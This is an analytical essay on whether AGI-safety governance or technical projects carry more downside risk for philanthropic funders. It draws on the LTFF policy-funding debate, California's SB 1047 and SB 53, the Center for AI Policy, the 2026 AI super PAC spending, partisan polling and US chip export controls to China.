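# Governance and technical projects in AGI safety: which carry more downside risk, and how funders should weigh them

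## What is being compared, and what counts as downside

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though there is no agreed test for it. AGI safety is the work of keeping such systems from causing a catastrophe, whether by accident, through misuse, or because people lose control of them. Philanthropists provide much of the money for this work, and they have to choose between governance projects, which try to change the rules and institutions around AI, and technical safety projects, which study AI systems or try to make them safer. Both kinds can fail or backfire, and funders disagree about which backfires more often and more badly.

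In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from around the end of 2020, grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser defines AI governance broadly, as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions, in companies as well as governments, that will affect what AI does to society. A governance project is work meant to change any of these. Two examples appear in Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*: $2.5 million in general support for GovAI, which researches AI governance and helps build a community of researchers, and about $1.17 million for the Safe AI Forum's work on AI policy.

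GovAI's work is mostly governance research, the study of what good AI rules and institutions would be. Policy engagement is the attempt to influence policymakers, elections or public opinion directly, by advising, lobbying or campaigning. The line between them is easy to cross, and Muehlhauser's own favourite precedent crosses it. In 1991, with the Soviet Union breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation, and Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote a report for it on who would control the Soviet arsenal. So far, research. Shortly before publication the authors presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged, and Carter stayed behind afterwards to help draft a bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. (Muehlhauser offers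 the case only as proof that technology governance can have a very large effect. He disclaims any likeness between AI and loose warheads.)

Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* reports that one large funder describes technical safety work as research that makes advanced AI more trustworthy, robust, controllable and aligned. "Aligned" means roughly that a system pursues what its designers intend. Technical work also includes measuring how dangerous a system is. One project might examine the activity inside a language model for signs that its answers mislead the user. Another might build a test of whether a model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen.

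Some projects fall in both classes. One example is a chip that keeps a tamper-resistant record of its computations, so that an inspector can check whether a company obeyed a legal limit on training large models. Engineers have to build the chip, but it has little use until the limit becomes law. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, reports that Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype and a major donor, lists "hardware-level AI controls" among his priorities. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work on "technical AI governance". The grant-listing site Granted AI describes this as the governance of computing power, the evaluation of models, and the development of standards. A funder can therefore classify the pathogen test above as governance, even though it is technical by the definition given here. Any tally of the harm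 each class has done will depend somewhat on how the person counting classifies such projects.

Three funders recur in the argument. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has been funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and has supported AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The bulletin's best guess, from public records, is that it gave the field about $400 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small, early-stage and speculative projects. It made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for Tallinn to pay for, on the advice of a panel of evaluators. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process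 Round* (2025) gives an expected total of $34.92 million for that year's round.

The question became public in 2022 through the smallest of the three, the LTFF. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, an applicant complained that the fund invited policy proposals but almost never funded them. Several applicants had reportedly been told that their projects carried high downside risks that the fund could not specify. The applicant admitted that the evidence was circumstantial. Asya Bergal, who headed the fund, replied that it regularly supported policy research and set a much higher bar only for projects involving contact with policymakers. Oliver Habryka, another of its managers, saw less downside in marginal bad alignment research than in marginal policy advocacy. Weeks later the applicant wrote that the two sides had mostly talked past each other. The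 applicant had been asking how funders handle risk, while much of Bergal's answer was that the rejected projects had little upside.

### Failure, variance and harm

"Risky" can mean several things, one of which is that a grant will probably achieve nothing. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* compares this to writing an unpublishable novel, which only wastes some of the author's time. The loss is limited to whatever the money and effort could have achieved elsewhere. Funders of early-stage work accept a lot of this risk. The team behind the LTFF's successor expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and relies on an occasional large success to make up for the rest, an approach known as hits-based giving.

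It can also mean that results vary widely. Suppose one project is certain to produce 10 units of benefit, and another has a one-in-ten chance of producing 100 and otherwise produces nothing. Both have an expected value of 10, and neither leaves anyone worse off. A donor making a single gift might reasonably prefer the certain one, but a fund that makes hundreds of grants has much less reason to, because the variation tends to average out as long as the grants don't all succeed or fail together.

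Here, downside risk means the chance that a project leaves the world worse than it would have been without it, and how much worse. Open Philanthropy's article illustrates the effect on expected value with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of the same benefit, a 20% chance of 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of producing nothing, its expected value drops to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though success is twice as likely as harm. A funder who looked only at success rates would miss this difference, because the chance of success is 40% in both cases.

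Grants can also create risk for the funder. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's departing head wrote that some of the grants he was most excited about, including work close to policy, had created legal or reputational risk for the charity that housed the fund. Such risk is a good reason for an organisation to hesitate, but it is weak evidence that the grants would have hurt anyone else. A funder who conflates the two will overestimate the danger to society of grants that cause it legal trouble.

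### Compared with what?

Harm in this sense is measured against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the project had not gone ahead. Comparing the world before and after the grant can make a project look better or worse than it was. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a first-year medical student who comes upon an injured pedestrian, announces that he knows first aid, and starts treating him. The patient improves, but a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance now doesn't, so the patient gets worse care than he would have had if the student had stayed away. Even here the overall effect is less clear, because the ambulance is now free for somebody in a worse state.

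The same test can shrink an apparent harm. If a safety researcher publishes a technique that also makes AI systems more powerful, and a company would have found it three months later anyway, the harm is only that the technique arrived three months early. Its benefit shrinks in the same way. In policy engagement, someone else will usually talk to the policymaker if the grantee doesn't. One contributor to the 2022 dispute complained that funders almost never assess this risk of not acting, even though the other person may be someone they would much rather the policymaker ignored. He had a point, but whether a lobbyist would take the grantee's place depends on the particular office and time, and applicants have every incentive to assume that one would.

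Money and staff could also be used elsewhere, so a project that does some good can still leave the world worse off if it draws them away from a better one. It is convenient to count this loss as an opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative use) and to reserve "harm" for damage the project itself causes. Otherwise every grant except the best one would count as harmful, and the word would no longer be useful.

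### Sign uncertainty

Open Philanthropy used the term "sign uncertainty" for doubt about whether achieving a goal would be good or bad, as distinct from doubt about whether anyone can achieve it. In Muehlhauser's examples, tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might raise it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics easier by increasing economic growth, or might leave too little time to prepare. He reported that such doubts came up more often in governance grants than in technical alignment grants, though he said technical grants have some too. This is one experienced grantmaker's impression, from years when both fields were much smaller.

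Sign uncertainty differs from the risk of poor execution. A clumsy campaign for an excellent law can turn legislators against the whole subject, even though the goal is good. Better staff and a good communications adviser reduce that risk, but if the goal itself is bad, they only make the project more likely to achieve it.

### A formula for the value of a project

These pieces fit into one expression:

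V = p[sB − (1 − s)H] − C

V is the project's expected value, p is the probability that it has any effect, and s is the probability that the effect, if there is one, is good. B is the size of the benefit, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost, including what the money and people would have achieved elsewhere. The project has no effect with probability 1 − p, produces the benefit B with probability ps, and causes the harm H with probability p(1 − s), so the expected harm is p(1 − s)H.

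Suppose a project has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, so p = 0.1, and B and H are both 100, with C left out for now. If the funder is 90% confident that the effect would be good, the value is 0.1 × (90 − 10) = 8, and the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1. If the funder is only 60% confident, the value is 0.1 × (60 − 40) = 2, and the expected harm is 4. The funder still thinks the project is more likely to help than to hurt, but its value has fallen by three-quarters and its expected harm has quadrupled. The table adds a case in which good and bad effects are equally likely, and one in which the possible harm is three times the possible benefit.

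| Chance the effect is good (s) | Value, H = 100 | Expected harm, H = 100 | Value, H = 300 | Expected harm, H = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | −6 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | −10 | 15 |

A project breaks even (V = 0) when confidence s equals (H + C/p) / (B + H). If B and H are equal and there is no cost, the break-even confidence is 50%. A cost of 2 units, with p still at 0.1, raises it to 60%, so the 60% project above now has a value of zero. The break-even point also rises as the benefit shrinks. With H at 100 and B at only 20, a funder needs more than 83% confidence even before counting any cost. This explains the 2022 dispute better than either side did at the time. If Bergal was right that the policy proposals she turned down had little to offer, a modest downside was enough to make them not worth funding, so her decisions need not have reflected extreme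 caution.

A small p reduces expected harm and expected benefit by the same proportion, so a hopeless campaign for a terrible law mostly wastes money. Funders should worry more about an able campaigner with a doubtful goal. If the quantity in brackets is negative, a more competent campaign does more expected harm because it raises p.

The formula is crude. It treats a project as doing either good or harm, but real projects often do both. It also combines sign uncertainty and bad execution in the single number s, so a funder who wants to know whether better staff would help has to separate them. Nobody observes these quantities, either. The formula's main use is to make two people who disagree about a grant say which variable they disagree about.

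### The other heavy tail

B and H are averages over many possible outcomes, and a few extreme outcomes may account for most of each. Effective altruists try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. One of their premises is that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and produce a substantial share of all the good done. Hits-based giving depends on this kind of distribution, which statisticians call heavy-tailed. In *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea start from this premise and argue that the usual arguments for a heavy tail of very good projects also support a heavy tail of very bad ones.

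One of the new arguments in the excerpts from *Counterproductive Altruism* concerns crowding out. When you take on a project that would be one of the great successes if it worked, there is some chance, perhaps a small one, that you deter a more competent person who would have succeeded, and then fail yourself. The loss is as large as the gain from your success would have been. Any project that could do enormous good therefore also risks an enormous loss, even if its goals are impeccable.

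Another argument starts from the way people estimate a project's effect, typically by multiplying many independent quantities, such as how many people it reaches and how much each of them gains. Such products spread over several orders of magnitude. Multiplying positive numbers never yields a negative one, so the argument also needs a factor that can be negative, and uncertainty about whether a project helps or harms supplies one. For AI grants, this implies that the features that make B large, such as a law that binds every leading developer or a technique that every developer adopts, tend to make H large as well.

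Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that a class of projects can do net harm even if almost every project in it does good. If ninety-nine of a hundred grants each produce one unit of benefit and the other produces 200 units of harm, the total is −101. They contrast this with the philosopher William MacAskill's earlier claim that the value of the best project in a class approximates the value of the whole class. When extreme outcomes can be either good or bad, the worst project matters as much as the best.

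The argument doesn't establish how heavy the harmful tail is for either governance or technical work. Kokotajlo and Oprea write about altruism in general, and in their crowding-out case they grant that backfiring may be less likely than succeeding. But the argument does imply that a record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each grant in that imaginary class carried an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of the disaster, a funder who made a hundred grants would still see no disaster about 37% of the time.

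## How policy engagement can damage the politics of AI safety

A campaign for an AI law can do harm even if the law never passes, because it can make legislators less receptive to better proposals later. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal listed four possible harms to explain why she was wary of funding contact with policymakers. One is pushing a bad policy, which does most of its damage once the policy is in force. The other three can follow from the attempt alone: the issue becomes partisan, its advocates come across as incompetent or unpleasant to work with, or an existing project discourages better advocates from getting involved.

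The next day Ian David Moss went through her list in the same thread. He had dealt with several funders in effective altruism and thought they overestimated the accidental harm from policy projects, especially young and entrepreneurial ones. Bergal conceded much of this, but not all.

### Making the issue partisan

An issue is partisan once politicians and voters take their position on it from their party. That can happen when a campaign ties the issue to one party's candidate, or when the issue's best-known champions and donors all support the same party. Partisanship hurts everyone who later needs the other party's votes, which can include technical researchers who want public funding or legal access to companies' models. Most bills in the United States need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so nearly everyone seeking legislation needs votes from both parties. The partisan divide can also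 last for decades, as it has among American politicians on climate change.

Moss thought ordinary advocacy was unlikely to cause this and that electoral politics was more likely to. In spring 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon, with pandemic prevention as his main theme. A super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him, but he lost. Moss called the campaign one of the riskiest things the community had taken on, but he saw no sign that it had politicised longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority. His working hypothesis was that trying to help people is not a very polarising idea.

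The test was weaker than that, as Moss partly acknowledged, because Flynn lost the Democratic primary and Republicans had no reason to attack him or his ideas. If he had won, many Republican strategists would have first encountered those ideas through a Democratic opponent backed by two of the party's largest donors. AI regulation also affects an industry with a great deal of money to lose, which pandemic prevention did not.

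Bergal nevertheless agreed that most grants were very unlikely to make an issue partisan. She added that the risk was correlated with being unusually successful at getting things implemented. If she was right, this harm is a serious concern for a donor to a super PAC but barely one for a fund that makes small policy grants. Staffing also matters, and experience can be a drawback. The applicant who began the dispute said people in policy worried that senior hires bring political baggage, whereas junior hires can work without attracting notice.

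### Leaving a bad impression

An advocate who prepares poorly, or asks for something the listener thinks absurd, can leave a bad impression that mostly harms other people. Bergal thought that badly run policy projects harm the rest of the field, so others in policy had a stake in the result. This was one reason she consulted them before making a borderline grant.

Moss answered that somebody off-putting or incompetent won't get far, so the funder loses little besides money. Bergal disagreed, replying that people who want to talk to policymakers often do get someone's attention, and that the listener forms an impression whether or not the policy goes anywhere. Her argument seems stronger. Getting half an hour with a congressional aide is much easier than getting a bill passed, so there must be a fair number of people who can get the meeting but make a bad impression in it.

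Moss also argued that growing press coverage and credible allies, including several billionaires, would shape policymakers' opinions far more than any single advocate could. Three months later Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed, and a jury eventually convicted him of fraud. Press coverage and a prominent ally did matter in the way Moss described, but they hurt AI safety advocates instead of helping them. Even policymakers who had never met an advocate now had a reason to distrust one, however well advocates themselves behaved.

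It is hard to know how long such an impression lasts. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, recalled that when the group started, the press treated AI safety organisations as the naive or corrupt pet project of billionaires. By the time it closed about two years later, he thought the press portrayed them as defenders of the public interest, and he gave CAIP part of the credit. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is even roughly right, a bad reputation in Washington can recover within a few years, much faster than parties usually change sides.

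There is also a problem with the evidence. Oliver Habryka wrote in the thread that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants, since publicity tends to hurt policy work. An aide who found a visitor ridiculous has no reason to announce it either. So the shortage of documented cases tells a funder rather little about how often this happens. (Habryka had a further worry that Bergal's list left out. He thought that trying to "get our guys into government" was somewhat uncooperative, and that it made the community around AI safety worse at thinking.)

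### Taking up the space

The last harm Bergal raised was that later advocates might feel encouraged, or expected, to work through an existing project. Moss doubted the premise, because policymakers sit inside a huge bureaucracy with many points of access, and one more group among the lobbyists and think tanks takes up very little room.

She conceded that the problem wasn't specific to policy and didn't really depend on the number of channels. Elsewhere in effective altruism, she had seen people perceive a space as taken, or feel awkward about competing with whoever was there. The harm is then that a new organisation never gets founded. This is the crowding out that Kokotajlo and Oprea describe, and it lasts at least as long as the incumbent does.

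A reader in Australia, where several groups were considering whether to unite, asked Bergal for examples and suggested that a single organisation might be slower and think too uniformly, and that damage to its reputation would hurt everyone. Two of the harms are in tension here, because a single organisation can keep clumsy amateurs away from ministers but leaves less room for other groups. If a funder supports five small groups instead, more people could do well, but more could also embarrass the rest.

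### A defeated bill and its successors

California's SB 1047 is a test of whether a prominent defeat hurts the chances of later bills. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, with several advocacy groups as co-sponsors, including one attached to the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. The dispute was therefore more within the Democratic party than between the parties.

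The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models had no oversight. He then asked a group of academics to work out what the state should do instead.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audits. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, co-written by Assemblymember Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315.

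It is hard to find lasting damage in this sequence. Newsom signed a second bill by the same author within a year, and the defeat may even have helped, because he could cite the academics' report when he signed. The case for harm is that SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, and that a more modest bill in 2024 might have become law a year earlier without provoking the industry. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had fought SB 1047, later gave $25 million each to a political network that wants a single national set of rules to override state laws. But any serious state bill would have given them a reason to do so, and nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed a stronger bill in 2025 if he had never seen SB 1047.

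Democrats control the governments of all three states, so their laws are almost no evidence of whether the fight made AI safety partisan. A vote in Congress is better evidence. In the summer after the veto, 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have limited the states' power to regulate AI (Tech Brew, 2025). At that point, Republicans were not treating state AI laws as a Democratic project.

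### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP came closer than most groups to what cautious funders had in mind. It was new and small, dealt directly with Congress, and asked for a lot. Its model bill would have required licences for advanced AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. Over two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

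The former employee quoted above was fairly unsparing about CAIP's mistakes. He wrote that it hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funding world told him that donors stayed away more because of these failings than because of any general dislike of advocacy, and he changed his mind. He wrote that nobody really knows whether the group achieved anything, but that nobody he talked to about the piece had argued that it did more harm than good.

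That is some evidence, because he had plainly looked for criticism and published what he got, but it is weak. People are reluctant to tell someone that their last two years of work made the world worse, and he doesn't describe asking the congressional aides, who were best placed to judge. The evidence suggests only that CAIP did no harm conspicuous enough for its peers to notice.

The record on partisanship is mildly reassuring. CAIP sought relationships with offices in both parties. One of the two congressional candidates it endorsed was a Republican, Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, who later pressed the heads of AI companies about their security commitments in language similar to CAIP's questionnaire.

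The evidence is mixed on whether one group's advocacy crowds out others'. The former employee argued that advocates for the same cause don't compete much for attention, because each meeting leaves the listener more interested in the next. His example was Representative Bill Foster, who came to CAIP's demonstration of AI risks and has since attended other groups' events. However, CAIP's executive director estimated that an average aide has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, a single bad meeting could use up all of that time.

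If CAIP had been keeping better advocates out, another group should have taken over its work on strong federal legislation after it closed. The former employee knew of none that had. But he was writing soon after the closure, and the shortage of money that forced CAIP to close would also have deterred successors.

### Protest groups

Protest causes the sharpest dispute over impressions. PauseAI US, which has more than 15 local groups, wants a global treaty against developing AGI until people know how to keep it safe and under control. It both protests and lobbies, and has held over 100 meetings with state and federal policymakers.

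Some people argue that radical groups help by widening the range of demands a politician can treat as normal. They say a law like SB 53 looks modest next to a treaty banning AGI, and that protesters show legislators that some voters care, which no think tank can do. Others argue that radical groups hurt. They expect a legislator who has seen a placard about human extinction to associate every later AI safety advocate with it, so that moderate groups spend their meetings distancing themselves from the protesters. Sociologists call both outcomes radical flank effects, and either can occur.

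Much depends on whether the demand or the tactics put people off. The demand looks less eccentric than it once did. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies shouldn't build AI until they can control it, in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that by October 2026 even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, so a temporary pause is much easier to defend than a permanent ban.

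Protest groups also differ in their tactics. PauseAI's marches are legal, whereas members of another group, Stop AI, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. A legislator may not know the difference. Researchers could test how protests affect moderate AI safety groups by showing each congressional aide a news story about a march, a blockade or something unrelated to protest, and then asking whether the aide would meet a moderate group. Until someone does that, funders must choose between two plausible accounts of the effect. The popularity of the demand is a reason to worry more about a protest group's discipline than about its message.

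### Money in the 2026 elections

If Moss was right that elections are the most likely way to make an issue partisan, the congressional elections of November 2026 were a far bigger test than the Flynn campaign. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and national rules that override state ones, launched in August 2025 with money from Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First was set up some months later to oppose it, and its donors include Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit, though Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the donation came on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Each network ran one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, an obvious precaution against becoming tied to one party.

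By its own figures, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) appeared. A tracker cited by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts spending by all AI super PACs lower, at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The success rates, 59% and 85%, don't show how much influence the groups had, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Shortly before election day, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

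The largest fight was the primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where Bores, the co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who, as Stan notes, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First's donors paid a lot to change very little, since the seat was going to a sympathetic Democrat in any case. The attack also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's own employees, and the group's only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again.

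The general election left AI safety looking more Democratic. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the author of an AI law in Colorado, both won House seats as Democrats with Public First's help. The Republicans it supported through an affiliated committee did worse, and several lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Democrats across the country also campaigned against the AI industry and its data centres. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, quote a Republican lobbyist who conceded that her party's message on AI had turned voters off.

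Most of this wasn't Public First's fault. Republicans of every kind did badly that night, including those Leading the Future supported. Nor did positions on AI always follow party lines. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for him, ended up in favour of state AI regulation. But the situation that Moss thought Flynn's defeat had averted has now partly come about. Many Republicans in Congress will encounter AI safety as the signature issue of Democrats whom a super PAC helped to elect. A spokesman for Leading the Future has already said that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

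### What the polls show

Public opinion has shifted more than politicians' positions have. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party's supporters who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Gap (Republicans minus Democrats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
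| 2022 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | +13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | −7 |

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults, and Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488. If each party makes up about half of the 2026 sample, the margin of error on the gap between them is a little over three points before adjusting for weighting. The seven-point gap in 2026 is therefore probably real, while the one-point gap in 2025 could be sampling error. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties hardly changed.

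Being concerned about AI is different from wanting rules for it, and the parties still largely agree on rules. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, found that majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The parties' answers were nearly the same when the AI Policy Institute asked about particular safety measures. In each party, 72% wanted compulsory tests before release, and 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch. The institute favours regulation and chose the questions, which may have inflated support overall, but the similarity between the parties is harder to explain that way.

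Democrats and Republicans diverge on AI policy when a question involves other countries or the president. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which Donald Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep a lead over China. In the Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought that Kamala Harris, his 2024 opponent, would have handled AI regulation better than he had. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas tested, so it reflects general partisanship more than views on AI.

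Trust also divides by party. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, as Mahoning Matters (2025) reported. A Democrat can want strict rules and still doubt that the current Republican administration would write good ones. A funder planning an international treaty should expect a partisan fight that a funder of domestic safety tests may be able to avoid.

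### Was AI becoming partisan anyway?

AI now affects jobs, electricity bills, relations with China and the president's own reputation. Any of these would be enough to divide the parties, even if safety advocates did nothing. The former CAIP employee made a version of this argument, and saw the question as whether careful advocates worsen the division or soften it. If he is right, a funder who stays out of politics for fear of polarisation gives up the benefits of advocacy without preventing the polarisation.

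The dates in Pew's table partly support him. The gap between the parties swung by 20 points between 2023 and 2026, from +13 to −7, and 14 of those points came before August 2025, when the first of the two super PAC networks launched. Election spending on AI can't have caused that part. Trump's return to office in January 2025 fits the timing better, as do the answers on jobs. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce employment rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 68%. But SB 1047 and most of CAIP's meetings also came before August 2025, so the dates don't rule out other kinds of advocacy as a cause of the earlier movement.

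If advocates are causing the partisan divide, the parties should split first over what advocates ask for, such as compulsory testing, and only later over jobs and data centres. So far the order looks like the reverse, but this comes from comparing different polls. Asking the same people the same questions every few months would give much more convincing evidence for one explanation or the other.

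Comparing districts would also help. Suppose Republican support for compulsory testing fell by six points in districts where Public First advertised for a Democrat, and by five points in similar districts where it didn't. Advertising could then account for about one point, and national politics for the other five. The comparison only works if the districts are alike, and they may not be, because super PACs don't choose where to spend at random.

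An experiment could avoid that problem. A pollster could describe the same AI safety bill to every respondent and randomly vary only the named supporter: a Democratic super PAC, a Republican senator, a protest group, or nobody. If Republican respondents support the bill less when the super PAC is named, advocates can do partisan damage simply by being visible, and the size of the drop roughly measures that damage. Voters' answers might still be a poor guide to Congress, where the damage would matter most. It would therefore also help to track whether Republicans keep cosponsoring AI safety bills after 2026, and whether they do so less often when the lead sponsor is a Democrat whom Public First helped elect.

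## How a policy that succeeds can make things worse

A campaign can avoid partisanship and a bad reputation and still do harm by winning, if its goal was mistaken.

Luke Muehlhauser asked whether tighter American and European rules would help or just favour less careful countries. When he wrote, Open Philanthropy had no settled list of policy goals worth pursuing, and he had some doubt about whether even the work he singled out for praise would do more good than harm.

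Suppose one country hosts all advanced AI development, which creates 10 units of risk a year. A new law would cut the risk to 6 if everyone stayed, but a share m of the work moves to a country where the whole industry would create 15. Total risk is then 6(1 − m) + 15m, which exceeds the original 10 if m is above 4/9, or about 44%. If the law would cut the risk at home only to 9, the threshold drops to about 17%. The threshold is also about 17% if the law would cut the risk at home to 6 but the whole industry would create 30 units abroad. A weak law that still drives developers away can therefore do more harm than a strict one.

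The calculation also leaves out how countries react to each other's laws. But it does show that people would have to find out how much a rule reduces risk at home, how much development goes elsewhere, and how dangerous the work is once it gets there.

### Rivals who learn to do without

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Because these controls restrict a rival directly, the fear is less that development will move elsewhere than that China will stop needing American technology. Donors had some part in the thinking behind the controls. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and Muehlhauser's list of helpful work included studies of the chip supply chain. The US government also had its own military and commercial reasons, so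 it is hard to say how much credit or blame any funder deserves.

Critics expect the harm to build up gradually. Chinese firms that can't buy from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, turn to Chinese suppliers, who spend the extra revenue on better products. Eventually China has a chip industry outside Washington's control, and American officials have lost leverage they might have used to negotiate safety limits. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), the economist Haishi Li says that Chinese chipmakers now have the whole Chinese market. Bernstein analysts forecast that Nvidia's share of that market could fall from 66% in 2024 to roughly 8%, according to Tom's Hardware.

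Scarcity may also change what Chinese engineers build. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted forks, the copies programmers make of a project to modify it, on the code-sharing site GitHub around major American policy announcements. Weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted after 2022 towards methods that save computing power. This matters for safety because many of the resulting models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

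These are only associations, though. The difference between the countries is one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks, and Chinese policy already favoured open-source software before the chip controls. Several strong Chinese models also came out in these years, and programmers would have wanted to copy those even without the controls.

The evidence that the controls slow China down is better. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI development, expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and a captive market doesn't fix that shortage. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations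 reached similar figures, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, using assumptions generous to Huawei.

Chinese firms have found ways around the controls. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that 24% of China's AI computing power is rented from data centres abroad and another 22% comes from smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled share higher, at roughly a third, with a wide margin of error. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that foreign data centres would need a licence to provide significant computing power to Chinese clients. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that within days Tencent warned of delays to a future model and Alibaba said it might scale back its data centres. These reactions suggest that domestic chips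 are not yet an adequate substitute.

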